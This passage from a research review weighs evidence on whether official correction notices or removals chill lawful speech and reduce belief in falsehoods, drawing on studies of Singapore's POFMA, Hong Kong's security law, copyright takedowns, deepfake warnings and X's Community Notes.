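The evidence suggests that people often leave copyright takedown notices unchallenged even when the notices are wrong. In the sample that Urban and colleagues checked by hand, at least one request in 25 named the wrong material. At that rate, about 360 of the notices from the rights holder that sent nearly 9,000 would have been wrong, but it received only seven counter-notices. That company may have been more careful than the average sender, but its error rate would have had to be about one-fiftieth of the sample's for it to have made only seven mistakes.

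Nobody has done a similar check on Singapore's directions, although it would be easier. The government publishes its reply to each statement, and much of the corrected material is still online. Independent fact-checkers could take a random sample of the unchallenged directions and judge each one.

Singapore's opposition Workers' Party wants a court to approve each direction on its merits, so that review no longer depends on recipients bringing a challenge. A court could manage Singapore's caseload of about 22 Correction Directions a year. By comparison, India's officials were sending platforms nearly 2,000 web addresses a day between March and July 2026.

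## What interviews, surveys and posting data show about chilled speech

Official registers, takedown archives and court files cover only speech that was published, so they leave out articles that editors dropped and posts that users wrote but decided not to publish. To find out how much lawful speech people withhold, researchers have to ask them or look for changes in what they post after a new law or a legal notice. They have done both, but the largest studies of posting concern copyright notices and laws much harsher than a correction law.

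### Fear and friction

People may hold back from speaking because they fear punishment. A state that prosecutes or publicly shames a few critics can keep many others quiet without contacting them. People may also hold back because a law makes them spend longer checking a claim or finding an official source for it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who studies censorship in China, calls this added burden "friction" and likens it to a tax on information. *Civil Society Responses to Singapore's Online "Fake News" Law* (Teo, 2021) applied both ideas to POFMA.

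Ong (2019), in *Online Repression and Self-Censorship*, models the decision simply: people censor themselves when they expect the costs of speaking to outweigh the benefits. Fear and friction both fit into this model. Let B be what publishing is worth to a writer, p the chance of an official response, L the loss that the response would cause, and C the cost of checking. The writer publishes if

B > p × L + C

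where p × L is the fear and C is the friction. In an invented example, a freelance journalist values a story at S$600. She sees a 1% chance of a correction order that would cost her S$10,000 in lost work and reputation, which counts as S$100, and checking the story takes S$300 of her time. She publishes. If the chance of an order doubles, her total cost is S$500 and she still publishes. But if the chance stays at 1% and ministries stop answering her questions, so that checking costs S$550, the total is S$650 and she drops the story.

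The journalist has to pay for checking even if every word of her story turns out to be true, while someone who invents a claim and posts it from a throwaway account does no checking and has little to fear from an order. Friction therefore affects careful people most, and theirs are the statements a falsehoods law is least meant to discourage.

Chilled speech is hard to measure. Alton Chua, who teaches at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, told Goh that the government had been restrained in using POFMA, but that it was hard to tell whether ministers had spared academics or academics had censored themselves. Either would result in few directions. A fall in posting is also ambiguous because lawmakers want people to withhold falsehoods, and a researcher who counts only the missing posts can't tell whether they were rumours or exposés.

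The people a law silences most completely are the hardest to find, because they have no posts to analyse and are unlikely to appear on a researcher's list of active commentators. In April 2019, before parliament passed POFMA, one of more than 100 academics who had signed a letter of concern predicted this kind of silence in New Mandala's *Singapore's online falsehoods bill will deepen a culture of self-censorship*. For each person at real risk of breaking the law, the academic expected countless others to decide that there were easier ways to live than writing about Singapore.

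### Seventeen interviews in Singapore

Teo interviewed 17 people in Singapore between September and December 2020, about a year after POFMA came into force. Teo recruited them individually rather than by random sampling. All 17 were active in online political debate, on their own or through an organisation, and five had been involved in a case in which a minister used POFMA. Eleven were activists, five were journalists or content creators, three were academics and three were other public figures, with some people in more than one group. Teo kept interviewing until the interviewees were mostly describing the same experiences.

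Eleven of the 17 had become warier of publishing online. Four attributed this to POFMA alone, and seven to POFMA together with other laws, such as those on defamation, contempt of court and wounding religious feelings. The other six did not think POFMA had changed the content of what they published, though most of them thought it gave the state another justification for acting against critics.

Punishment under POFMA was not the main worry. Most interviewees thought the law softer than the state's other controls and did not expect ministers to use its harsher powers. Those who had received a direction described getting an email that identified the offending words, then making a quick edit to insert the notice. One activist and academic contrasted this "clear and low-cost compliance" with other laws, which can lead to an expensive trial or a long investigation.

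The interviewees worried much more about their credibility. Ministers had used POFMA against obvious COVID-19 hoaxes, and interviewees feared that the public would put them in the same category if they received a direction. They said newspapers and members of the public repeated the government's press release, often uncritically, and that this crowded out the interviewees' other work. Roberts calls this flooding, in which a state drowns out a message instead of blocking it. One journalist responded by adding caveats to reports to look less biased.

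Most interviewees also said POFMA had pushed them to use more evidence, which takes time. One journalist estimated that political news often took twice as long to produce as a human-interest story because POFMA and other press controls required extra checking. An activist who had received a direction now ignored many online requests for help because there was no way to verify them. Interviewees most often mentioned the Singapore Democratic Party's dispute over employment figures, which showed them that a speaker could start from official data and still receive a direction.

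Two journalists at outlets with no link to the state believed government bodies had become less willing to answer their questions. They reasoned that a ministry once had to respond before publication or lose its chance to comment, but could now stay silent and attach its version afterwards through a Correction Direction. An editor may refuse to run a story about a state body without its comment, and one of the two journalists described a significant story that had waited for years because officials would not respond. That journalist thought POFMA had made such situations worse.

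It is unclear how much of this silence POFMA caused. Officials ignored some journalists before 2019, Singapore has no freedom of information act, and Teo notes that other outlets may have had no such trouble. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is specific to correction laws, because a ministry that could only remove an article would still have a reason to give its side before publication.

POFMA burdened some groups in the sample more than others. The academics and climate activists thought the government did not intend to use it against them, partly because they could cite published science and partly because the government had given assurances about academic freedom. Activists on LGBTQ+ issues said they were less likely to campaign online where no official statistics existed, for example on how often the state had used the law against sex between men. When the government holds the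 evidence on a subject, demanding better evidence can limit what people discuss.

Some interviewees had the opposite experience. One recipient of a direction said that POFMA had put the organisation's message "through a global loudspeaker", and another said it had increased their online reach more than tenfold. Both credited foreign news coverage. Recipients also felt obliged to answer in public, since silence might look like an admission, and they published point-by-point rebuttals. A group of more anti-establishment activists were willing to accept sanctions, and some of them set out to provoke the government so that the public would notice its powers.

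These are real gains for the people concerned, but they don't cancel the losses. A little-known writer probably can't turn a direction into publicity the way an activist with an international following can. The tenfold figure comes from the recipient and measures attention, not agreement.

Teo says the split of four, seven and six can't be read as percentages of Singaporeans, because the interviewees were far more engaged in politics than the average citizen. The sample also probably understates the effect in one respect, since all 17 were still taking part in political debate and it includes no one who had given it up. The fear may have grown since 2020. The interviewees doubted that the state would use criminal penalties, but in 2026 it put an activist on trial for the first time for allegedly defying a direction.

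### What the surveys measure

Surveys reach many more people, but most are about the general climate for speech. Ong analysed answers from 10,216 people in eight Southeast Asian countries in the fourth wave of the Asian Barometer survey. Among politically engaged social media users, those with higher incomes were less likely to express their political opinions, but only in the countries where online repression was most severe. This fits the cost model if richer people have more to lose.

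Ong's article came out at the end of April 2019, five months before POFMA took effect, so it cannot measure that law's impact. It also cannot isolate the effect of any other single law, because a country's repression score reflects many laws, arrests and habits at once. The pattern did not appear in the milder countries, which is a reason to doubt that every restriction on online speech produces mass self-censorship. Fear probably has to reach a certain level before it has that effect. Friction can discourage posting at any level of fear, because checking takes effort even when nobody expects arrest.

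Another survey covered 548 people in the UK, recruited mainly through social media. Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements about speaking up, staying silent and fearing government punishment for their political views. Respondents who scored one point higher on fear of punishment scored about 0.11 points lower on willingness to speak out and 0.16 points higher on staying silent, after controlling for political orientation and appetite for risk. These differences are small, and appetite for risk mattered much more.

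The survey took place amid controversy over the UK's Online Safety Act, but its questions were about government punishment in general, so it too measures a climate rather than the Act's effect. The 16 people who preferred not to state their politics scored 3.83 on staying silent, well above the 2.43 of the most liberal respondents. People who are cautious online may be cautious with researchers too, and many will not fill in a survey at all.

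A Singapore survey covered POFMA by name, but it measured confidence in the law rather than chilled speech. After the 2020 general election, researchers at the Institute of Policy Studies asked eligible voters whether regulations like POFMA had reduced the amount of false information online during the campaign. Carol Soon, who led the work, told Goh that 39% were confident that they had, 41% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 20% disagreed. YouGov conducted the survey online with 2,018 eligible voters between 13 and 21 July, within two weeks of polling day (Neo, 2020, *Report on Forum on Internet and Media Use in GE2020*).

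This is lukewarm support for a law at the height of its use. It is also only an opinion about effectiveness, and respondents could not know how much false information they would have seen without the law. The answers don't show whether POFMA chills speech, since a person might believe it works and still keep quiet because of it.

Soon, Pang and Quek (2026), in *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025*, surveyed 2,071 voters in the weeks after that election and found that 66.9% were confident that state regulation could protect elections from the risks of AI. They did not ask about POFMA, and by then Singapore had a separate law against realistic fakes of candidates, so the 28-point gap between this result and the earlier one does not show that confidence has risen.

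Both election surveys contain evidence that people did not generally stop speaking about politics. Expressive use of social media, which the researchers define to include writing posts and leaving comments about the election, rose between 2015 and 2020, although POFMA took effect during that period, and rose again by 2025. However, the pandemic had forced most of the 2020 campaign online, which would have increased posting under almost any law. The measure also doesn't distinguish comments praising a minister from comments accusing one of lying, and political posting could rise each year even while journalists drop their riskiest stories.

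### Hong Kong before and after its security law

Studies of actual posts don't depend on what people are willing to admit. On 30 June 2020, China's legislature enacted a national security law for Hong Kong, effective immediately. It created crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign countries, defined broadly enough to cover political speech. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) looked for signs that users of Twitter, now X, were censoring themselves by deleting old posts or avoiding sensitive subjects in new ones.

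To measure deletions, Wang and Mayer took archived tweets from 2019, before the law existed, and checked in 2022 whether each tweet and its account were still publicly available. They compared about 264,000 archived tweets from people who gave Hong Kong as their location with tweets from a random sample of users who had stated any location, and with tweets from users in three other cities.

| | Hong Kong | Taipei | Tokyo | New York | Random sample |
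|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts since made private | 8.9% | 11.1% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Accounts since deleted | 14.9% | 11.9% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Tweets since deleted, from accounts still public | 34.1% | 33.9% | 27.9% | 28.6% | 15.0% |

Wang and Mayer found that Hong Kong users had deleted 34.1% of their old tweets, compared with 15.0% for the random sample, and concluded that Hong Kong users were more than twice as likely to delete past posts. But users in Tokyo and New York, which had no such law, had also deleted old tweets at nearly twice the random sample's rate. About 13 points of the 19-point gap between Hong Kong and the random sample also appear in those cities, so the law is the most likely explanation for only the remaining five or six points.

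Users in Taipei deleted almost exactly as much as users in Hong Kong, which further complicates the result. Wang and Mayer suggest that the law chilled Taiwanese users too, since it claims to apply to people outside Hong Kong and many Taiwanese travel to China. That is possible, but the figures would look the same if users in both cities had another reason to delete old posts, such as a wariness of Beijing that predated the law. The method also shows only that a tweet was gone by 2022, so its author could have deleted it during the 2019 protests.

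However, about 36% of the Hong Kong tweets containing politically sensitive words had become inaccessible, compared with 56% of all Hong Kong tweets in the archive. If Wang and Mayer calculated both shares in the same way, people did not single out their political tweets for deletion, which frightened users presumably would have done.

The evidence on new posts is stronger. Wang and Mayer collected about seven million tweets by 1,500 Hong Kong users from January 2019 to mid-2022, and about eight million by a comparison group of the same size. They measured the share of tweets containing words that Chinese chat apps censor for political reasons, or similar words popular in Hong Kong. This share peaked during the protests of August 2019 and rose again in the summer of 2020. It dropped quickly after the law took effect, kept declining, and never returned to its earlier level. Over the same period,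 the share of tweets about games, music, food and travel stayed roughly steady.

That steadiness rules out the simplest alternative, that Hong Kong users were just losing interest in Twitter. But the end of the protests would have reduced political talk anyway, and Wang and Mayer acknowledge that they did not separate the two causes. The true decline was probably larger than the one they measured, because they collected the tweets in August 2022, and any political tweets from 2019 that users had deleted by then were missing from the "before" period.

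Talk about COVID-19 also kept falling, even in March 2022, when Hong Kong had its worst wave of infections. The law did not forbid discussion of the virus. People may have decided that anything close to politics was unsafe, or they may have discussed the outbreak somewhere less public.

An earlier study by Tanash and colleagues, which Wang and Mayer cite, found a similar pattern in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016, when people deleted many more tweets and posted fewer politically sensitive ones. In both places the state was arresting people. Hong Kong's police arrested at least 100 people under the new law in its first six months, at least 24 of them in cases involving charges over speech. Nothing comparable has happened under POFMA. The Hong Kong data are evidence that a criminal law with visible arrests can change what people in a city talk about within weeks, but they are a poor basis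 for predicting the effect of an official notice beneath a post.

### People who received takedown notices

Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, studied 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received a copyright takedown notice from automated enforcement software, and about 5.2 million of their tweets. They used an interrupted time series, which extends each account's earlier trend beyond the notice and compares it with what the account did next. On average, the accounts tweeted less after the notice, and their daily number of public tweets, which had been growing, began to decline.

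The p-values were below 0.001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop. But a p-value does not measure the size of the drop, and with millions of tweets even a slight change would be statistically significant. People are also more likely to receive a copyright notice in a week when they post a lot, and most people post less after an unusually busy week, with or without a notice. According to an earlier summary of the study, which one of the researchers quoted in an interview with Lumen, the notices date from January and February 2020, so any later tweets would overlap with the first lockdowns, when everyone's habits changed.

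Even if the notices caused the whole decline, some of the lost tweets would have been infringing. A football fan who stops posting match clips after a notice is complying with copyright law. If the fan also stops posting opinions about football, that is a chilling effect, but a count of all tweets includes both losses.

*Copyright's Chilling Tale of Content Moderation* (Fiesler and Zacher, 2021) draws on a 2017 survey of 2,376 people who make fan fiction, fan art and similar work, conducted with the help of the Organization for Transformative Works, a fan group. This evidence is closer to lawful speech because many fan works are arguably fair use, though software can mistake them for infringing copies. In Authors Alliance's *The Missing Stakeholder of DMCA 512* (2020), the researchers concluded that mistaken takedowns and chilling effects were both harming people who had infringed nothing,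 and that the stakes were especially high for small creators, who depend on platforms for their audience. Because the fan organisation circulated the survey, people with a grievance about copyright were probably more likely to answer, so the accounts are better evidence of how the harm happens than of how common it is.

Copyright notices chill speech through some of the same mechanisms seen in Singapore. An uploader who has received a mistaken notice faces friction, because they have to learn some law before deciding whether the next upload is safe. The threat of losing an account after repeated complaints works more through fear. Public shame is mostly missing, since the platform sends its notice privately.

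### Would a removal chill more than a correction?

None of these studies directly compares corrections with removals. Teo's interviewees had experience of corrections, the copyright studies cover takedowns, and the Hong Kong research covers criminal penalties. The studies also differ in country, subject and decade, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the remedy.

A removal takes away the author's post and its audience, and the author may never learn who asked for it, as happened to Raman Kumar in India. It should therefore cause more anger and more caution than a correction. But a correction publicly marks the author as a source of falsehoods, which Teo's interviewees feared most. A writer with a reputation to protect might prefer to lose one post quietly, while someone posting anonymously with no reputation would presumably prefer the correction.

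An experiment could settle part of the question. Some platforms already respond to misleading posts in more than one way under their own rules. Where those rules allow either a correction or removal, a willing platform could choose between them at random for each post. It would delay action on a third group for comparison, using only posts that were unlikely to hurt anyone in the meantime. Researchers would then record what the posts' authors published over the next three months. Fact-checkers who did not know which group an author was in would rate a sample of posts from this period and from the months before.

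Suppose, with invented figures, that authors in all three groups published ten posts a week on public affairs beforehand, and that afterwards the delayed group publishes 9.5, the corrected group 9 and the removal group 6. Subtracting the delayed group's decline of 0.5 leaves a loss of 0.5 posts a week from corrections and 3.5 from removals. If the ratings show that the removal group went from eight accurate posts and two false ones a week to five accurate and one false, removals suppressed three accurate posts for every false one, before allowing for the delayed group's decline.

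Such a trial would have to be large, because people differ so much in how often they post. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d posts a week at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 16 × s² ÷ d² authors in each group, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely authors vary. If s is 10 and d is 1, each group needs about 1,600 authors. Singapore's 146 Correction Directions, many of them to the same few recipients, would provide far too small a sample even if every recipient took part.

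Researchers would also need to ask users why they had changed their habits, since posting data alone can't show whether the cause was fear, inconvenience or boredom. *Privacy and Legal Automation* combined a survey with an analysis of 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received copyright notices. Researchers should also study each user's followers, because a public sanction is partly a message to those who see it.

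The trial would still miss much of the effect of a law. A platform's label does not carry a minister's name or the threat of prosecution. A correction law also places the burden of checking on everyone who writes about the government, including people who never receive an order, so all three groups would already bear it.

Detecting chilled speech requires comparing people a new law affects with people it doesn't. *Legal Threats and Online Dissent* (Magesan, Morales and Muço, 2026) does this for a 2020 Turkish law that required social media companies to open local offices and give the government user data on request. The paper uses seven million posts by more than 700 Twitter users to compare people who had publicly criticised the law with groups it was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities, before and after it took effect.

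The same method could work for corrections and removals if one country adopted a correction law and a similar country adopted a removal law at about the same time. Researchers would compare political reporters with sports reporters in each country, then compare the two gaps. They would need to start collecting posts before either law passed, because they couldn't collect posts that had already been deleted.

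## What experiments show about belief and spread

Psychologists test corrections by showing volunteers a falsehood, correcting it for some of them, and comparing what the groups believe afterwards. This design doesn't suit removal, which mainly helps people who never see the falsehood. The benefit of removing a post depends on how many more views it would have received, which researchers can estimate from data on how posts spread.

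### How far a correction lowers belief

Researchers usually express the effect of a correction as d, the difference between two groups' average beliefs divided by the standard deviation. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín of the University of Pennsylvania combined dozens of experiments on false claims about science and concluded that debunking did not, on average, succeed. In the corrected version of their paper, the effect was d = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

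Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed two opposite measurements. Some experiments measured how much belief fell after a correction. Others measured how much false belief remained, compared with people who had never seen the falsehood, and Chan and Albarracín had entered those results as negative numbers. In an invented example, people rate a claim's truth at 30 out of 100 if they have never seen it, 70 after seeing it, and 50 after a correction. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 20 points higher than among people who never saw the claim. Averaging +20 and −20 gives zero, as if the correction had done nothing. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and concludes that the diet had no effect.

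Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never claimed corrections were useless, and estimated the effect of corrections alone at d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). At that size, about 65% of people who saw no correction believe the falsehood more strongly than the typical person who saw one. The true effect is probably smaller, because the collected studies included fewer weak results than expected, which suggests that researchers publish successful corrections more readily than failures. Simmons got 0.48 from the same data with a different statistical model and advised against quoting any of these averages because the experiments differ so much. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both sides accept that corrections lower belief and usually don't undo all of the falsehood's effect.

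### Who issues the correction

People are more likely to believe a correction if they trust its source. According to *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, readers in one experiment believed a correction more when the person making it seemed expert and honest. The source's political allegiance may matter less. In the experiment described in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), fact-checkers lowered belief in political falsehoods whatever their politics, and conservatives responded especially well to fact-checkers from the other side.

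These results suggest that a minister's correction should persuade more people when it concerns case numbers, on which readers have reason to consider the ministry expert, than when it concerns an accusation against the minister.

The most favourable evidence on Singapore's notices is a 2023 survey with 1,004 responses by RSIS, a research institute at Nanyang Technological University. *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024) reports that in each of ten cases, more than 80% of respondents said they believed the official clarification rather than the original post. Just over half thought the law effectively prevented falsehoods from spreading, and slightly more than a third thought it stopped people from creating them.

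These answers do not show how many people the notices persuaded, because the survey had no comparison group that saw only the posts, and many respondents may have doubted the posts already. Ng and Loke (2020), in *Is this pofma?*, searched a Singapore Telegram group of more than 10,000 people for 17 COVID-19 claims that the government had corrected in early 2020. Only six of the claims appeared, in about 0.05% of messages, and the people who raised them were mostly sceptical. Ng and Loke acknowledge that the group's members may have been better at spotting rumours than the average Singaporean. To isolate the effect of a minister's name, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same notice attributed to a minister, a court or a newspaper, or to see no notice.

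### How long the effect lasts

In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 6,983 people, questioning participants repeatedly after they read a fact-check. Belief in the false claims fell immediately, but the effect had largely disappeared within two weeks. In one experiment, the researchers randomly varied the delay and sent some people short reminders to think about accuracy. The reminders made the correction last significantly longer. According to *Lessons learned*, a summary of research on such reminders from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a fact-check weakens after about five to seven days, and a reminder can preserve its effect for up to two weeks.

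Other studies have had mixed results. According to the literature review in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), fact-checks tested in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still had a detectable effect after two weeks, but the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Great Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks.

Corrections fade partly because people forget them. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tested people again a month after a correction. Those who had forgotten the correction drifted back towards their old belief, but not beyond it. Careful studies have generally not found the "backfire" that some psychologists once feared, in which repeating a falsehood to correct it makes people believe it more. Earlier work by the same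 team found that people remembered a correction better if it showed the false claim and the true facts together, with each labelled. A Correction Direction that puts the government's facts beside the original post comes close to this format.

Leaving the falsehood up can make people believe it more, however, because they tend to rate a statement as truer when they see it again. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants and puts this effect at g = 0.37, where g is a measure much like d. Wahlheim and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect occurred even though the repeated headlines were labelled false. A notice on a post also reminds only the people who return to that post, so someone who scrolls past the correction once and hears the rumour again three weeks later has probably lost most of the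 benefit.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A viewer can accept that a video is fake and still think worse of the person in it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments, with 175 people in 2022, 275 in 2023 and 223 in 2024.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers showed Americans a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official, who appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They made it by swapping one actor's face for another's. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. A 2024 experiment in the UK used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer who confessed that someone had seen her eating meat.

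Before watching the video, some viewers read a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In 2023, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Afterwards, everyone rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero marked "impossible to say". A fake confession is no evidence either way, so zero is the sensible answer for a viewer who knows it is fake. Viewers then explained their answers, and the table shows the share who judged the person guilty because of the video.

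| Experiment and video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, fake bribe video | not tested | not tested | 53.3% |
| 2023, fake bribe video | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| 2023, real bribe video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| 2024, fake influencer video | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| 2024, real influencer video | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

In the control groups, which could not hear the confession, 12.0% in 2022 and 10.4% in 2023 judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video. The specific warning therefore helped a good deal, but many viewers still relied on the video just after the researchers had told them it was fake.

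Some of these viewers didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the result. In 2022, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In 2024, 15 of the 30 who agreed did the same. Warned viewers in 2022 also rated Carter less suitable for a public position than the control group did.

The main objection is that Carter and his story were invented, so viewers may have treated the confession in the fake video as part of a plot, as a film audience does. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out, although nobody's written explanation mentioned it. Their groups were also small, with 34 people seeing the fake video after a specific warning in 2023.

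Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used much larger groups, with 1,250 people in each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning shown to some viewers beforehand said the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was likely to be false. Warned viewers thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had seen no video. In one experiment the researchers also told some viewers that the witness had fraud convictions. When these viewers were also warned, the video still had about half the effect it had on unwarned viewers who believed the witness was a respected doctor.

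Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning alone leaves a gap in the story. Readers learn that the witness is fake but not who drove the car, so the politician remains the only suspect. A simple denial can't fill that gap, but a correction can if its issuer knows the answer, as Singapore's health ministry did when it explained its COVID-19 count.

Better fact-checks may do more than Clark and Lewandowsky's warning did. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested 2,085 people with fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, whether the forger had used AI or ordinary editing, while text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

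Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues had a less encouraging result with real politicians, as Petrova (2026) reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. They showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine speech or a manipulated one, such as a clip of Nancy Pelosi seeming to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Viewers mostly found the fakes hard to believe, yet thought less of the politicians afterwards. Point-by-point fact-checks made the clips even less believable but did not repair the reputations. The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician, and had largely faded by the end of the week.

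The difference may be because Hameleers's viewers doubted the clips from the start, so a fact-check had little false belief to correct. The remaining damage came from having watched the politician apparently say something repellent. Only removing a clip before people see it would prevent that harm. This harm also seems to fade soonest, though a week may still be too long in a campaign.

### "Made with AI" and "false"

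Unlike a "false" label, a "made with AI" label doesn't indicate whether an item is true, only how it was made. An AI-drawn chart can be accurate, and a genuine photograph with the wrong date can mislead. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but not to state what really happened.

Readers interpret labels differently depending on their wording. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, cites earlier work in which people correctly took "AI generated" to describe how an item was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A platform that labels a harmless AI illustration "manipulated" is therefore accusing its creator of trying to mislead people.

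Labelling a message as AI-generated may also do little to make its argument less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, although most readers believed the label. This is reasonable, since an argument for paying athletes is no better or worse because a machine wrote it. Labels matter more for factual posts. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels lowered belief in online content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it.

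Mistaken labels can make people doubt true content. When Clark and Lewandowsky also put their deepfake warning on the real bribe video, the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the 2024 experiment it fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found that falsely calling an authentic political speech misinformation lowered its credibility for at least three days. The second round of that experiment had 788 participants.

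A politician can use the same effect as a defence. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* explains that calling a true story fake both gives supporters an excuse to disregard it and suggests that a rival is behind it. Under a correction law, a minister could attach that claim to the recording itself.

General warnings are worse than specific ones in this respect. In 2023 the general warning did not make viewers more likely to think the video they watched was fake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt even when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using general warnings.

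Labels also affect the items around them. The implied truth effect occurs when people see warnings on some false items and assume that items without a warning are accurate. If a platform labels 30 of 100 false posts, for example, readers may trust the other 70 more than if it had labelled none. The law professor Eugene Tan raised the same worry about statements that Singapore's ministers leave uncorrected. But Spearing and colleagues note that in other studies, warnings about AI lowered trust in true and false items alike. In their own experiment, warned viewers also had less trust in a voiceover that introduced the fake witness. Which effect occurs may depend on whether readers think the labeller checks everything, but either would make readers worse at telling true items from false ones.

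### Community Notes on X

The largest body of data on corrections outside the laboratory comes from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to other people's posts. Other users rate each note, and X displays it only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The post stays up, as it does under a Correction Direction, but no official decides whether it is false.

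Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts for which users had proposed notes between March and June 2023. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these, over the 48 hours after its note appeared, with a group of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose and weighted the posts in each group so that their views, likes, replies and reposts matched the noted post's up to the time its note appeared.

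| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |

Notes nearly halved further reposting but barely reduced viewing, so most people who would have seen the post still saw it, now with a correction attached. Chains of reposts also became shorter, which means notes mainly interrupted the spread from person to person. Reductions were larger for posts with pictures or video, and for posts whose notes raised concerns about altered media, which is encouraging for the use of notes against deepfakes.

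To test the method, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and correctly found no effect in that hour. The method still has a weakness, because posts that earn a note may be more obviously false than posts whose notes fail, and so might have lost momentum anyway. Notes also appear only when people with different views agree, so an official notice on a disputed political claim would probably have a weaker effect.

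The lifetime figures are small because notes arrive late. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed 1.8 million notes and found that published notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the post. Only 11.5% of notes reached enough agreement for publication, and longer delays lowered the chance of reaching it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers about 30,000 health notes, gives shorter median waits of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict on it. Some very slow notes probably raise the 65.7-hour average, since X lets a note collect ratings for two weeks. But 87.9% of the health notes never received enough ratings for any verdict.

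Correction notes from other users do not seem to make the people who receive them post fewer misleading posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares accounts before and after their first correction with accounts that had received none. In one of its analyses, the corrected accounts posted detectably fewer misleading posts on only two of the first ten days, and the drop was no bigger than some of the differences that already existed before the correction. The result also suggests that public correction did not frighten users into silence, since that should have reduced their misleading posts along with everything else. But a note from other users carries no threat of prosecution, so the finding may not hold for a minister's direction.

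### A removal and a correction at 24 hours

Figures from Slaughter and colleagues can be used to roughly compare notes with removal. A note cut later views by 13.5%, or 5.5% of all the views the post would otherwise have had, so about 41% of the views (5.5 / 13.5) were still to come when the note appeared. If X had deleted the post then, it would have prevented all of them, more than seven times as many as the note did. But most people who saw the post after that also saw the note, and some of them will have believed what the note said.

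Suppose a deepfake would attract a million views if nobody intervened, and that each view is by a different person. Suppose also that the number of views still to come halves every 12 hours, so that after t hours the share remaining is

2^(−t/12)

The 12-hour figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for X, because the curve reaches the 41% mark after about 15 hours, close to the time a typical health note takes to appear. After 24 hours, 750,000 people have seen the clip, so removing it then prevents the remaining 250,000 views.

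A correction at the same hour prevents 13.5% of those views, or about 34,000. The other 216,000 people see the clip with a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky's 2023 experiment provides a basis for estimating how much the warning helps them. The fake video raised the average guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's without a warning and 0.91 points with one, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. If the warning works equally well here, it does as much good as preventing about 136,000 of the 216,000 views. Adding the 34,000 prevented views brings the total to 170,000, or 68% of what the removal achieves.

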